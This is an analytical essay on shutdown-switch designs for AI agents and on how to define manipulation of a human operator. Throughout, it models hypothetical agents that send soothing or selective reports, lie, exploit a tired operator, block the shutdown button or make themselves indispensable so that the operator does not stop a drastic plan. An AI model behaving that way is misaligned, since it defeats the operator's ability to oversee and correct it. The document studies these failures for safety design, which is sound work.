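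*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an agent that can change how people evaluate its actions. It defines influence as any departure from how those evaluations would have developed if the agent had done nothing, so even a truthful warning counts as influence if it changes them. One objective scores outcomes by the evaluations people would have had if the agent had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues object that this forgoes the chance for the AI to help people judge better than they would have alone. Another objective uses a single, privileged standard that the designers believe is correct. Designers who choose the informed operator as the baseline are also privileging one standard, and they have to justify that choice.

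Carroll and colleagues' own proposal tries to avoid favouring any one standard. It allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction from every state of mind she could reach. Among the allowed policies, it chooses one that can't be improved from one of those states without making it worse from another. In the running example, this would rule out the drastic plan even while the operator knew nothing about it, because she would object if she understood it. But alarming reports could make her panic, and if she would object to ordinary work in that state, the rule forbids ordinary work too. Carroll and colleagues find that in many settings only inaction passes. All eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, even though the analysis assumes full knowledge of how people evaluate outcomes and how those evaluations change. A better model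 of the operator would therefore make her informed decision easier to predict, but designers would still have to decide what information she should have and who should give it to her.

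## Influence that the agent has no reason to avoid

A design can stop the agent from gaining by influencing whether the operator presses the switch without giving it a reason to avoid that influence. These two properties are easy to confuse because, in most of the examples so far, the agent misled the operator in order to influence her decision, so removing that motive left it no reason to mislead her. But an agent does many things for reasons unrelated to the switch, and some of them change what she knows.

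### Control incentives and how to remove them

A causal influence diagram is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, with the agent's decisions and its utility specially marked. For the uncorrected agent in the running example, one chain of arrows is

reporting policy → operator's beliefs → press → utility.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses such diagrams to define a control incentive. The test starts with a policy that is best for the agent and changes only one variable, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision. The agent has a control incentive over that variable if the change alters its expected utility for every best policy. The uncorrected agent does best with soothing reports, which are worth 17.86. If the operator received those reports but pressed as she would have after candid ones, the agent would get 8.8, so it has a control incentive over the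 press.

For an agent to have a control incentive over a variable, the variable must be useful to the agent, and the agent must be able to affect it. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to its utility. Whether the agent has the incentive then depends on the payoffs, but no payoffs can create one without such a path.

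Causal indifference sets the button's state by intervention, which removes the causal path to utility through the operator's press. If the operator has a backup, though, the agent's reports can still affect utility by changing her beliefs and, through them, her use of the backup. The agent therefore keeps a control incentive over her beliefs.

Carey and Everitt also depict utility indifference as an agent that acts as if the button were fixed at "not pressed". This makes the version by Soares and colleagues look better than it is, because under that version the agent can still gain by changing which runs contain a press.

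The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea of cutting a path. With Z for the delicate part of the world and ā for the default action, the score of another action, a, is the utility that would result if Z stayed as it would have been after ā:

U(a, Z_ā).

The diagram for this score has no path from the action to Z, so an agent that maximises the score has no control incentive over Z. Causal indifference is the special case in which the designer cuts the path from the agent's first decision to the press.

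Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such an agent from one that tries not to influence Z or tries to keep it constant. They compare one use of the method to asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, which may still be large.

### A meeting worth 0.1

Suppose that candid reports lead to a meeting at which the agent has to go through them with the operator, and that soothing reports make the meeting unnecessary. The time saved is worth 0.1 by U_N. Under causal indifference, and with no backup available, the two policies now score

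candid: 18 + 4 = 22

soothing: 18.1 + 4 = 22.1.

The agent sends reassuring reports to get out of a meeting, and the real operator almost never stops the drastic plan. The operator's failure to stop it adds nothing to the agent's score.

The same 0.1 breaks the tie under the other designs that produced one. With exact compensation from the actual situation, soothing reports score 18.1 against 18, and the margin is the same in Holtman's planning world. Under the informed baseline, the agent still prefers to skip the meeting, but it abandons the drastic plan because an informed operator would have stopped it.

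*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the broader term "impact incentive" for an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. The agent that avoids the meeting has an impact incentive on the button press but no control incentive over it, and the operator is as badly informed as if the agent had been trying to influence the button press.

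Designers might respond by excluding more causal paths from the agent's objective. If the operator calls the meeting because the reports worry her, soothing reports save the agent time by changing her beliefs, and a path-specific objective that treats her beliefs as Z will leave that saving out. But soothing reports may also be quicker to write, since the agent doesn't have to investigate or explain side effects, and that saving doesn't depend on her beliefs. To exclude it, designers would have to stop the agent from counting the time it spends on reports, and they usually want it to count its time.

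### Carey and Everitt's example

Carey and Everitt give a smaller example in which both kinds of indifference fail. The operator is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on. The agent first decides whether to manipulate her. If it doesn't, she requests shutdown exactly when she wants it. If it does, an operator who wants shutdown fails to request it half the time. The agent then sees whether she made a request, and shuts down or carries on. (The formula with their diagram has "and" and "or" the wrong way round. Their description and analysis both require the version given here.)

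The agent's normal reward is 1 for carrying on, plus a side benefit γ if it has manipulated the human. For example, flattering her might keep her paying for a subscription. γ can be any positive amount and doesn't depend on what she requests. The agent's shutdown reward is 0 for shutting down and −1 for carrying on.

A utility-indifferent agent makes its first decision by the normal reward it expects if no request comes, which is 1 + γ if it manipulates her and 1 if it leaves her alone. A causally indifferent agent adds a second term, for the case where someone has set the request to "shut down" by hand. It obeys in that case whether or not it has manipulated her, so the second term is the same either way and manipulation still gains it γ. Both agents therefore manipulate her, however small γ is. Both then do what she asks, but in a quarter of all cases she wanted the agent to stop and didn't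 ask.

If the agent shuts down, the operator's utility is 0, and if it carries on against her wishes, her utility is −4. Carey and Everitt put her expected utility under manipulation at −1/4, which is worse than having the agent shut down at once. Their printed payoffs don't produce this figure. They make her lose 1 even when the agent does work she wants, which would bring the expectation down to −1.5. The reported figure does follow if wanted work is worth 1.5 to her:

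0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25.

With those payoffs, she would have expected 0.75 from an agent that left her alone. The size of her loss depends on the payoffs, and if wanted work were worth more than 2 to her, her expected payoff would be positive even after being manipulated. But whatever her payoffs are, any γ at all is enough for the agent to give up half of the requests she would have made.

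### Ties and omissions

Without the meeting, candid and soothing reports tie again at 22, so the agent's utility doesn't determine which it sends. Designers could add a rule that the agent should be candid whenever the scores are equal, but exact ties are rare because candour usually takes some work. If the work of writing candid reports lowers their score by even 0.01, to 21.99, the rule doesn't apply.

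Often the agent can influence the operator without saying anything to reassure her. Suppose it has sent a candid report, and the operator has misread it and thinks the drastic plan is routine. One more message would correct her. If sending it lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 and the agent gains nothing from her understanding, it won't send the message. Carey and Everitt identify this as a remaining flaw in causal indifference. It would be odd to say that this agent is trying to control whether she presses the switch, though its silence has much the same result as a lie.

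Self-interest can give the agent a reason to be candid about ordinary work, because an informed operator can help, while still favoring soothing reports about the drastic plan. Suppose her advice adds 0.5 to each ordinary run if the agent is candid with her. Fully candid reports then score 22.4 and beat soothing ones, even with the meeting. But the agent scores 22.42 if it is candid about ordinary work and soothing about the drastic plan, because it gets her advice in four runs out of five and avoids the meeting in the fifth. The operator then has an agent that is reliable about everything except what she most needs to hear about, and its good record elsewhere gives her more reason to trust it.

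### Testing the argument

The case against relying on indifference alone can be set out in four premises.

1. The correction makes the agent's score independent of its effect on the press.
2. The agent picks the policy with the highest score.
3. Some policies that keep the operator from pressing when she has reason to press also raise the score in another way, or save the agent a cost.
4. Nothing else in the score outweighs that gain.

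So the agent will sometimes keep the operator from pressing the switch, even though it has no control incentive over whether she presses it. Carey and Everitt prove that indifference can be enough, but only by separately assuming that the operator stays vigilant.

The designs are meant to make Premise 1 true, and a critic can grant it. If it fails, for example because the compensation is slightly wrong, the agent also has a direct motive to influence the human, which does not help a defender of indifference.

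Premise 2 might fail for an agent that settles for any policy above some threshold. For example, with a threshold of 20, it could send either kind of report. This makes deception less certain but gives the agent no more reason to be candid, so the operator would be relying on luck to get a candid report.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim about how the world usually is. The best reason to doubt it is that the operator's judgement may be what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that only an agent aiming at it will upset it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are subject to influences from many directions. An operator who learns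 about the task mainly from the agent has less of this protection. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with no control incentive over something may still affect it systematically while pursuing another goal. The saved meeting, for example, favours soothing reports every time, as consistently as a motive to influence the operator would.

Designers can try to make premise 4 false. One way is to make the agent unsure what an informed operator would decide and make its objective depend on the answer, which gives it a use for her judgement. In the earlier example, such an agent gained 0.72 from candour, far more than a meeting is worth. Designers could also write the value of an informed operator into U_N, but they installed the switch because U_N may contain mistakes, and the value they write could be one of them. A penalty for influencing the operator would need some way to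 tell bad influence from good.

### Thornley's reply

Thornley gives an answer that bears on premise 3, which is that deliberate manipulation always takes some effort, so an agent that won't give up anything to change the chance of a press won't attempt it. The reply has some force. To deceive an operator, an agent has to work out what she believes, invent an account that fits, and keep to it, all of which takes effort that it could have put into its task. If the agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press, even a tiny loss should be enough to make it leave her alone.

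Thornley's own design gives the agent incomplete preferences, so it violates the Completeness premise of his Second Theorem. The agent has preferences only between futures in which the button is pressed at the same time. Between futures with different press times, it has what he calls a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown may still have none after a small rise in the accountant's salary. Thornley wants agents to regard early and late shutdown as this second person regards the two careers, so that no improvement to either creates a preference between them. Designers then don't have to calculate exactly how much to compensate the agent.

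He adds a principle called Timestep Dominance to cover uncertain outcomes. The agent compares two options separately for each time someone might press the button. If one option is at least as good for every press time and better for some, the agent prefers it. In his example, the agent can leave the button alone or block it, and blocking makes an early press much less likely.

| | Leave | Block |
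|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early press | 90% | 10% |
| Total utility if the press comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Total utility if the press comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected total utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because blocking loses 1 whenever the press comes. Thornley also points out that if an agent has no incentive to manipulate the button, any incentive against doing so is enough to deter it. A trained dislike of manipulation would therefore not have to be as strong as in an agent that badly wanted to avoid shutdown.

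All of this depends on manipulation leaving the agent worse off overall. Suppose that blocking the button earns 2 in the first step instead of nothing, because the locked door that keeps people away from the button also keeps out thieves. The totals for blocking rise to 2 and 4, compared with 1 and 3 for leaving the button alone. Blocking is now better no matter when someone presses the button, so Timestep Dominance requires the agent to block it.

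The same happens with influence over people, as with the operator who presses at random in one run out of five and whom the agent can keep too busy to press. The agent leaves her alone if distracting her makes it 0.05 worse off in every run, but distracts her if doing so also saves the meeting and makes it 0.05 better off overall. A weak dislike of manipulation would prevent this only if it outweighed the gain, and designers can't know in advance how large such gains will be.

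An informed operator is an even harder problem for this design. As Thornley states Timestep Dominance, the agent compares average results among runs that share a press time. Under candid reports, only the ordinary runs go without a press. In the running example they average 10, compared with 18 for the runs without a press under soothing reports. Runs with a press are worth 4 under either policy, so soothing reports dominate even without the meeting. If soothing reports slightly lower the result in every run, neither policy dominates the other, and the agent may send either kind.

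If an agent avoids needless effort, as Thornley argues, it will tend to leave the operator uninformed, because staying silent takes less effort than explaining. Designers can change this to some extent by making disclosure automatic. If a log of the agent's actions goes straight to the operator, hiding something takes extra work, which the agent has a reason to avoid. But few people can follow the raw log of a long task. If the operator relies on the agent to summarise it, the summary that takes the least effort is still a short one with nothing alarming in it.

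## What counts as manipulation

An indifferent agent may leave its operator uninformed because that takes less effort. Designers could add a rule against manipulating her, but the rule needs a definition of manipulation that still permits honest influence, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Other accounts combine these ideas, and a significant minority of philosophers think manipulation takes too many forms for any definition to fit.

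The entry separates two questions, which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong, though an answer to one limits the answers to the other. Someone who counts every influence except coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and also thinks manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion is legitimate. Designers mainly need an answer to the first question, because the agent has to be able to identify which of its acts the rule covers.

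### Six cases

Six cases can serve as a test of the candidate definitions. In each, the agent from the running example has found the drastic plan.

1. Candid warning: the agent explains the plan and what it would destroy, and the operator presses.
2. Selective report: every sentence is true, but the agent leaves out the side effect she would object to, and she doesn't press.
3. Warm tone: the report is complete and she understands it, but it is so warm that she worries less and lets the plan go ahead. A plainer report of the same facts would have led her to press.
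4. Good work: the agent has run her records so well for so long that she can't manage without it. She understands the plan, but stopping the agent would now do more damage than the plan will, so she doesn't press.
5. Late message: the agent describes the plan fully and accurately, but in the last minutes of her shift. She is tired and puts off the decision until morning, and the plan goes ahead overnight.
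6. Useful lie: the agent tells her, falsely, that it has started leaking personal data. She presses, as she would have done if she had known about the plan.

The agent did good work because that was its task. In the other five cases, it acted to affect whether she pressed the switch.

Most people would probably call the selective report, the late message and the useful lie manipulative, though some would excuse the lie. Few would say the same of the candid warning or the good work. The warm tone is harder to judge because every report has some tone, and a cold one might frighten the operator more than the facts warrant.

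The Stanford entry has an example of why influence can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't justify this bump. Similarly, an agent has to choose some tone and time for its message, but it may still do wrong by choosing them for their effect on her judgement.

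### Any change in the chance of a press

On the broadest definition, an act is manipulative if it makes the operator more or less likely to press the switch than some other available act would. To apply this definition, designers would only have to estimate how often she presses the switch, without knowing anything about her mind or the agent's reasons.

All six cases count as manipulation under this definition, including the candid warning and the good work. Silence also counts, because a candid report would have made a press more likely. Whenever two available reports would lead to different chances of a press, the agent breaks the rule by sending either one. The definition also doesn't depend on when the presses occur, so it doesn't distinguish candid reports from the policy that moves every press to ordinary work.

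*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* objects to similar definitions, some of which count all intentional influence as manipulation, while others count any significant change in a person's preferences. People's preferences change without anyone manipulating them, and many systems are useful because they influence people. A program that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises is supposed to change what the student believes, and the student can consent to this.

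In one game from *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), an agent sees a number and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on what the number is. The agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more by steering the other player to a particular wrong number. When the researchers removed the signal's effect on the bet from the agent's training, the agent stopped deceiving the other player but learned nothing useful, because influencing the bet was its only way to earn a reward.

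*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) raises the same difficulty when it begins by describing manipulation as a means of getting someone to do what she was not initially inclined to do. This is only a starting point, and on its own it would count the candid warning as manipulation. It also fits the selective report badly, because the operator was already not inclined to press the switch and the agent only keeps her that way.

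### False beliefs

A narrower definition counts an act as manipulative if it causes the operator to believe something false. The useful lie counts, and so does the selective report, because the operator wrongly concludes from true sentences that the plan is harmless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a similar example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes.

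In this simple form, the definition also covers honest mistakes. If the agent sends a candid report and she misreads it, the agent has caused a false belief. Ward, Everitt and two co-authors gave a formal account of deception in 2023 that deals with this by adding conditions about the agent. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent deceives someone about a proposition if three things hold:

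1. The agent intentionally causes the person's decision.
2. The person believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The agent does not believe the proposition.

The account defines belief by behaviour. A person believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if she had observed that it was false. For example, after reading a selective report, the operator leaves the button alone, as she would if she had checked and found no drastic plan. She would have pressed it if she had found one, so she believes that there is no drastic plan. The agent, which is about to carry out the plan, doesn't believe this, and it left out the side effect so that she wouldn't press the button. It has therefore deceived her without stating anything false. The third condition requires only that the agent lack the belief, so an agent that doesn't care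 whether its reports are true can also meet it.

Sahbane and colleagues applied the account during training by letting their agent adopt a better policy only if a check found no deception in it. In the betting game, the agent learned to report the number honestly every time, which earned as much as any honest policy could. So a definition of deception can allow useful influence that a ban on all influence would rule out. But the check went through every possible situation and assumed that the other player always responded in the same known way. Designers can't list every situation an operator might face, and they seldom know how she would have acted on information she never received.

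The warm tone and the late message don't count as deception, because the operator's beliefs are accurate in both cases. The verdict on the warm tone is less certain than it looks, because an operator who knows about the plan but no longer worries about it behaves much like one who thinks there is no plan. A test that infers beliefs from behaviour could mistake her calm for ignorance, particularly if it compares her with an operator who learned of the plan from a plainer report.

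Many familiar kinds of manipulation also leave the target's beliefs unchanged. The Stanford entry lists guilt trips, nagging and threats to withdraw a friendship. An agent could plead truthfully with the operator every time she reached for the button, and she might still give in to end the pleading.

### Weakened reasoning

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, classify persuasion by how it works. On their definition, an AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, strengthen or change what people do, believe or prefer, and it does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same sort of effect, but it works differently:

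1. It exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, or it misrepresents information.
2. It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Neither condition depends on what the system intended or whether the person ended up worse off. This makes the definition easier to apply to a language model's output, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) does so in a series of experiments.

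The candid warning is a clear case of rational persuasion. The useful lie is manipulation because it misrepresents information, even though it leads to the right decision. El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as a pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it but other reasons can outweigh that one. A person can therefore call the lie manipulative and still think the agent was right to tell it. The selective report can reasonably be read as manipulation too, if leaving out the one fact that matters misrepresents the rest, but the definition doesn't settle how much an agent may leave out of a summary.

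The late message is harder to classify. It contains nothing false, and tiredness is not a cognitive bias, although tired people may rely more on heuristics. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) has a definition that fits this case better, in which online manipulation is using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by targeting and exploiting "decision-making vulnerabilities". An operator at the end of a long shift is clearly vulnerable in this way, and an agent that has worked with her for months could predict when she will be most vulnerable.

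Whether the warm tone is manipulative depends on what part emotion should play in good judgement. Lowering her worry improves her reasoning if the worry distorts her view of the facts, but if it is an appropriate response to what the plan will destroy, the warm tone weakens something she needs. El-Sayed and colleagues report a long dispute about this, in which some psychologists argue that intuition and emotion often serve people better than deliberate analysis. The same question arises when an agent makes someone more worried. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking give most people no new information but don't seem clearly manipulative. An urgent, vivid warning about the drastic plan would be much like those pictures.

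Counting only influence that bypasses reasoning altogether is too narrow a way to avoid the dispute, as the Stanford entry explains. This test would include subliminal advertising, if such advertising worked as people imagine, but exclude flattery, guilt trips and exaggeration, because the person still thinks about what to do. It would also exclude the selective report, since the operator reasons perfectly well from the information she has.

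Designers need to say how sound reasoning differs from degraded reasoning, and even small choices of wording raise this problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. An agent could likewise tell the operator that its plan keeps 90% of an archive or that it destroys 10%. Even if it gives both figures, it has to put one first. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They describe a fitness coach who gives a client good scientific reasons to exercise while making him ashamed of his body.

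Good work does not count as manipulation under this definition, which seems right as long as the agent was only doing its job. But an agent could also make itself indispensable on purpose, so that stopping it would do too much damage. The operator would still be reasoning soundly from true beliefs when she concluded that she shouldn't press the switch. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably treat this as coercion or exploitation, which they distinguish from persuasion and leave aside. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, which she then makes rationally. A rule against manipulation in this sense would therefore not prevent the agent from doing this, so designers would need another rule.

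### Intended influence

Another definition counts influence as manipulative when the agent intends it. Intention is hard to attribute to software, but it can be defined by what the agent would do if the outcome no longer depended on its actions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) both define intention this way.

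On Ward and colleagues' account, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative just as good for it. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U ; π] ≤ E[U ; π̂, with Y fixed as π would have left it],

and if no smaller set would do. The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps out side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to collect the insurance. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

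In the running example, soothing reports are worth 17.86 to the uncorrected agent and candid ones 8.8. Suppose the operator were guaranteed to press exactly when she does after soothing reports. Candid reports would then also be worth 17.86, and the agent would have no reason to prefer soothing ones. The agent therefore intends her not to press.

The causally indifferent agent sends the same soothing reports to get out of a meeting, which scores 22.1 instead of the 22 it would get from candid reports. If the operator were guaranteed not to press, candid reports would still score 22, so the agent doesn't intend to keep her from pressing. If there were guaranteed to be no meeting, candid reports would also score 22.1, so the agent intends only to avoid the meeting. The two agents send identical reports with identical effects on the operator, but only the uncorrected one manipulates her under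 this definition.

A definition of manipulation that requires intent adds nothing to a design that already removes the agent's incentive completely. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal model contains the same path that a control incentive requires. Causal indifference removes that path for the switch, so an agent designed this way can never intend to affect whether the operator presses it, however badly it misinforms the operator.

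If intent to influence is the test, the candid warning also counts as manipulation, because the agent sends it to get the operator to press the switch. A definition based on that intent alone can't distinguish informing someone from deceiving her. Intent makes more sense as one condition among several, as it is in the account of deception.

The formal details matter when an agent has more than one reason for acting. Suppose soothing reports would also let the uncorrected agent avoid a meeting, which raises their value to about 17.96. Even if the operator were guaranteed not to press, candid reports would now be worth only about 17.9, slightly less than soothing ones. On a simple version of the test, the agent would therefore no longer intend to keep her from pressing, although preventing the press accounts for nearly all of its gain. Ward and colleagues avoid this result by testing outcomes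 in sets. The two policies become equally valuable if both no press and no meeting are guaranteed, and neither guarantee is enough alone, so the agent intends both outcomes.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whether the agent intends an outcome depends explicitly on the alternatives, because the definition compares the agent's act only with a chosen set of reference acts. They note that people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing. In the running example, silence is worth as much to the agent as soothing reports. If silence is the only reference act, the two are therefore equal even before any outcome is guaranteed, so the agent intends nothing about the press by sending soothing reports. The agent does intend her not to press if the reference act is sending candid reports.

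Designers could widen the definition to include indirect intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. Bob would then intend to destroy Alice's car, and the agent that avoids the meeting would intend the operator's failure to press, if it could predict that failure. But the wider definition would also count people's reliance on an agent as intended whenever the agent could predict that its good work would lead to it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a more selective view, held by the philosopher Baron, that a manipulator need not be aware of an intention to manipulate and need only pursue some aim while being reckless about the means. This describes the agent that avoids the meeting fairly well, but designers would have to decide how much care an agent owes its operator before they could call it reckless.

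Designers need a way to find out what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin.

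They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get help to the patient. But in another trial, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that she already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach her. More plausibly, the added sentence led the model to recognize what the instructions were for or to give more weight to avoiding harm.

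A tester could tell an agent that its button is disconnected and see whether its reports become more candid. But the message might have unintended effects, since a capable agent might suspect a test or conclude that people had begun to distrust it. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches the agent's real intentions only under strong assumptions, including that the agent chooses the best policy after every such change.

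### Four factors together

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation by four factors and examines the difficulties with each:

1. Incentive: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
2. Intent: the system acts as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective.
3. Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
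4. Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

The paper doesn't settle on a formula for combining the four conditions. A cautious designer might require all of them, so that honest agents don't break the rule by accident. The selective report meets all four. The candid warning fails at least covertness and harm, and the good work fails intent.

A definition of manipulation that requires an incentive can exclude manipulation an agent has picked up by imitation. A language model can learn manipulative phrases from novels and internet posts, even if nothing in its later training rewards them. But a definition that leaves out intent would count accidents as manipulation. An agent that tries actions at random during training may once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded and never repeat it, and it would be strange to call that manipulation.

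Covertness is the factor with the most support among philosophers, and it is still common in technical work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Whether this applies to the agent with the switch depends on what has to be hidden. If the designers have told the operator that the agent maximises U_N, its objective is not hidden, and even the selective report might not count. If the influence itself must be hidden, the selective report does count. But the operator can see the late message and the warm tone, and just doesn't realise why the agent chose them. The Stanford entry describes a view on which a hidden intention is enough, because people are less likely to resist when they don't know what someone intends.

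No version of the covertness criterion covers nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats open influence as persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it and as coercion if she doesn't. That division seems too simple for an operator who knows the agent is playing on her guilt and could press the button at any time, but gives in anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the more moderate position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that people need to consider cases where relying on it would backfire.

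Harm raises a problem particular to the switch. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites a definition under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this definition, designers need to know what is good for the operator. But they installed the switch because they didn't trust U_N. If they could calculate harm reliably, they could use the same calculation to improve U_N and would have much less need of a switch.

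The useful lie does no harm in this sense, so it wouldn't count as manipulation if all four factors were necessary. One could reply that lying to the operator harms her autonomy whatever the outcome, but then the harm condition would exclude very little, because nearly any covert and intentional influence would do the same. Lawmakers have tended to require more than harm to autonomy. The European Commission's proposed ban on manipulative AI, as El-Sayed and colleagues quote it, requires both an impaired ability to make an informed decision and actual or likely significant harm.

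### Departure from a baseline

Under the last definition, an act is manipulative if it leads the operator to decide differently than she would have in some chosen baseline. Applying it doesn't require knowing the agent's intentions or having a theory of sound reasoning, but the result depends on which baseline is chosen.

In the silent baseline, the agent does the same work but sends no reports, and the operator doesn't press the switch. She doesn't press it after the selective report, the warm tone or the late message either, so none of them counts as manipulation. The candid warning and the useful lie do count, because they lead her to press it. Influence therefore counts as manipulation only when it gets the operator to stop the plan, which is nearly the reverse of what designers want.

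Under the informed baseline, an inspector explains the plan to the operator in a neutral tone when she is rested, and she presses the switch. The candid warning leads to the same decision, so it no longer counts as manipulation, but the selective report, the warm tone and the late message do. The agent's good work does not count if the inspection takes place after she has come to rely on the agent, because she would then leave it running even if she were fully informed. If the baseline is instead how she would have decided before she relied on the agent, the good work counts as manipulation.

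The only clear error with this baseline is that it misses the useful lie, which leads to the same press as the truth. Such a lie can still do harm, because the operator usually has more decisions to make after the press. She will look for a data leak and find none. She may then conclude that it was a false alarm and restart the agent, with the drastic plan still in its memory. She may also take its next warning less seriously. Designers could catch the lie by comparing her beliefs as well as her decision with the baseline, but they would then have to decide which differences in belief matter, since no report will leave her with exactly the beliefs the inspector would.

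Choosing the baseline involves value judgements that can be hard to see in the arithmetic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* asks what the absence of a recommender system would mean. It might mean random recommendations, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all, and people's politics might develop differently in each case. Similarly, if the baseline is an inspector's neutral description of the plan, someone has to decide how alarming that description should sound.

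The paper suggests an alternative, which is to ask people beforehand how they would like a system to affect them and afterwards whether they approve of the change. An operator could say in advance that she never wants important news at the end of a shift, which would deal with the late message without any theory of manipulation. Her later approval is weaker evidence. She can object to a selective report only if she discovers what it left out, and if the agent has made her fond of it, she may approve of its warm tone. An agent that can influence her decision about the plan may also be able to influence what she later thinks of that decision.

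### Working without a sharp definition

Designers may not have to choose a single definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford entry, a good account should offer guidance about particular cases even if manipulation has no strict definition. People also already regulate manipulation without agreeing on what it is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, and that rules against related conduct are spread across contract, consumer and employment law.

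The paper also argues that some measures are worthwhile however manipulation is defined. Greater openness about how a system works helps people decide whether and how to use it, even if covertness is not essential to manipulation. Changing a system's incentives to influence people can keep it from learning to manipulate them, even though manipulation can also arise without an incentive.

A switch makes the task narrower still, because designers need to protect only one decision and don't have to say what is wrong with every kind of influence on a person. They can write specific rules for that decision, such as requiring the agent to report every side effect above a certain size, state nothing it has reason to think false, and send important news at the start of a shift. They can also set a standard for the operator's decision instead of the agent's conduct, as Carey and Everitt do with their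 condition of vigilance.

The main argument against this approach is that an agent will look for whatever the list leaves out. If the rules cover omissions and timing, it may use tone instead, or bury the crucial fact in a four-hundred-page report. El-Sayed and colleagues present their own catalogue of persuasive mechanisms as only a starting point. Without a definition, designers also can't prove that an agent never manipulates anyone. They can only collect evidence that it hasn't done so in the ways they thought to check.

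That objection is weaker if the agent has little reason to search for loopholes, which the indifference designs try to ensure. It also applies to precise definitions. An agent that maximises its score under an exact rule will tend to act just inside the boundary, and every definition here either puts the boundary in the wrong place for some cases or relies on something designers can't measure. A vague standard that people apply afterwards is harder to plan around, but it requires people the agent can't easily sway.

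The definition based on weakened reasoning comes closest to ordinary judgement on the six cases, but it would be the hardest for designers to turn into a formula. The informed baseline comes almost as close and is easier to calculate if designers can predict what an informed operator would do. To write a practical rule, designers could start with acts like the selective report, which count as manipulation under every definition except departure from silence. They could have someone other than the agent decide about tone and timing.

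| Definition | Candid warning | Selective report | Warm tone | Good work | Late message | Useful lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement, roughly | No | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any change in the chance of a press | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weakened reasoning | No | Yes | Disputed | No | Probably | Yes |
| Intended influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
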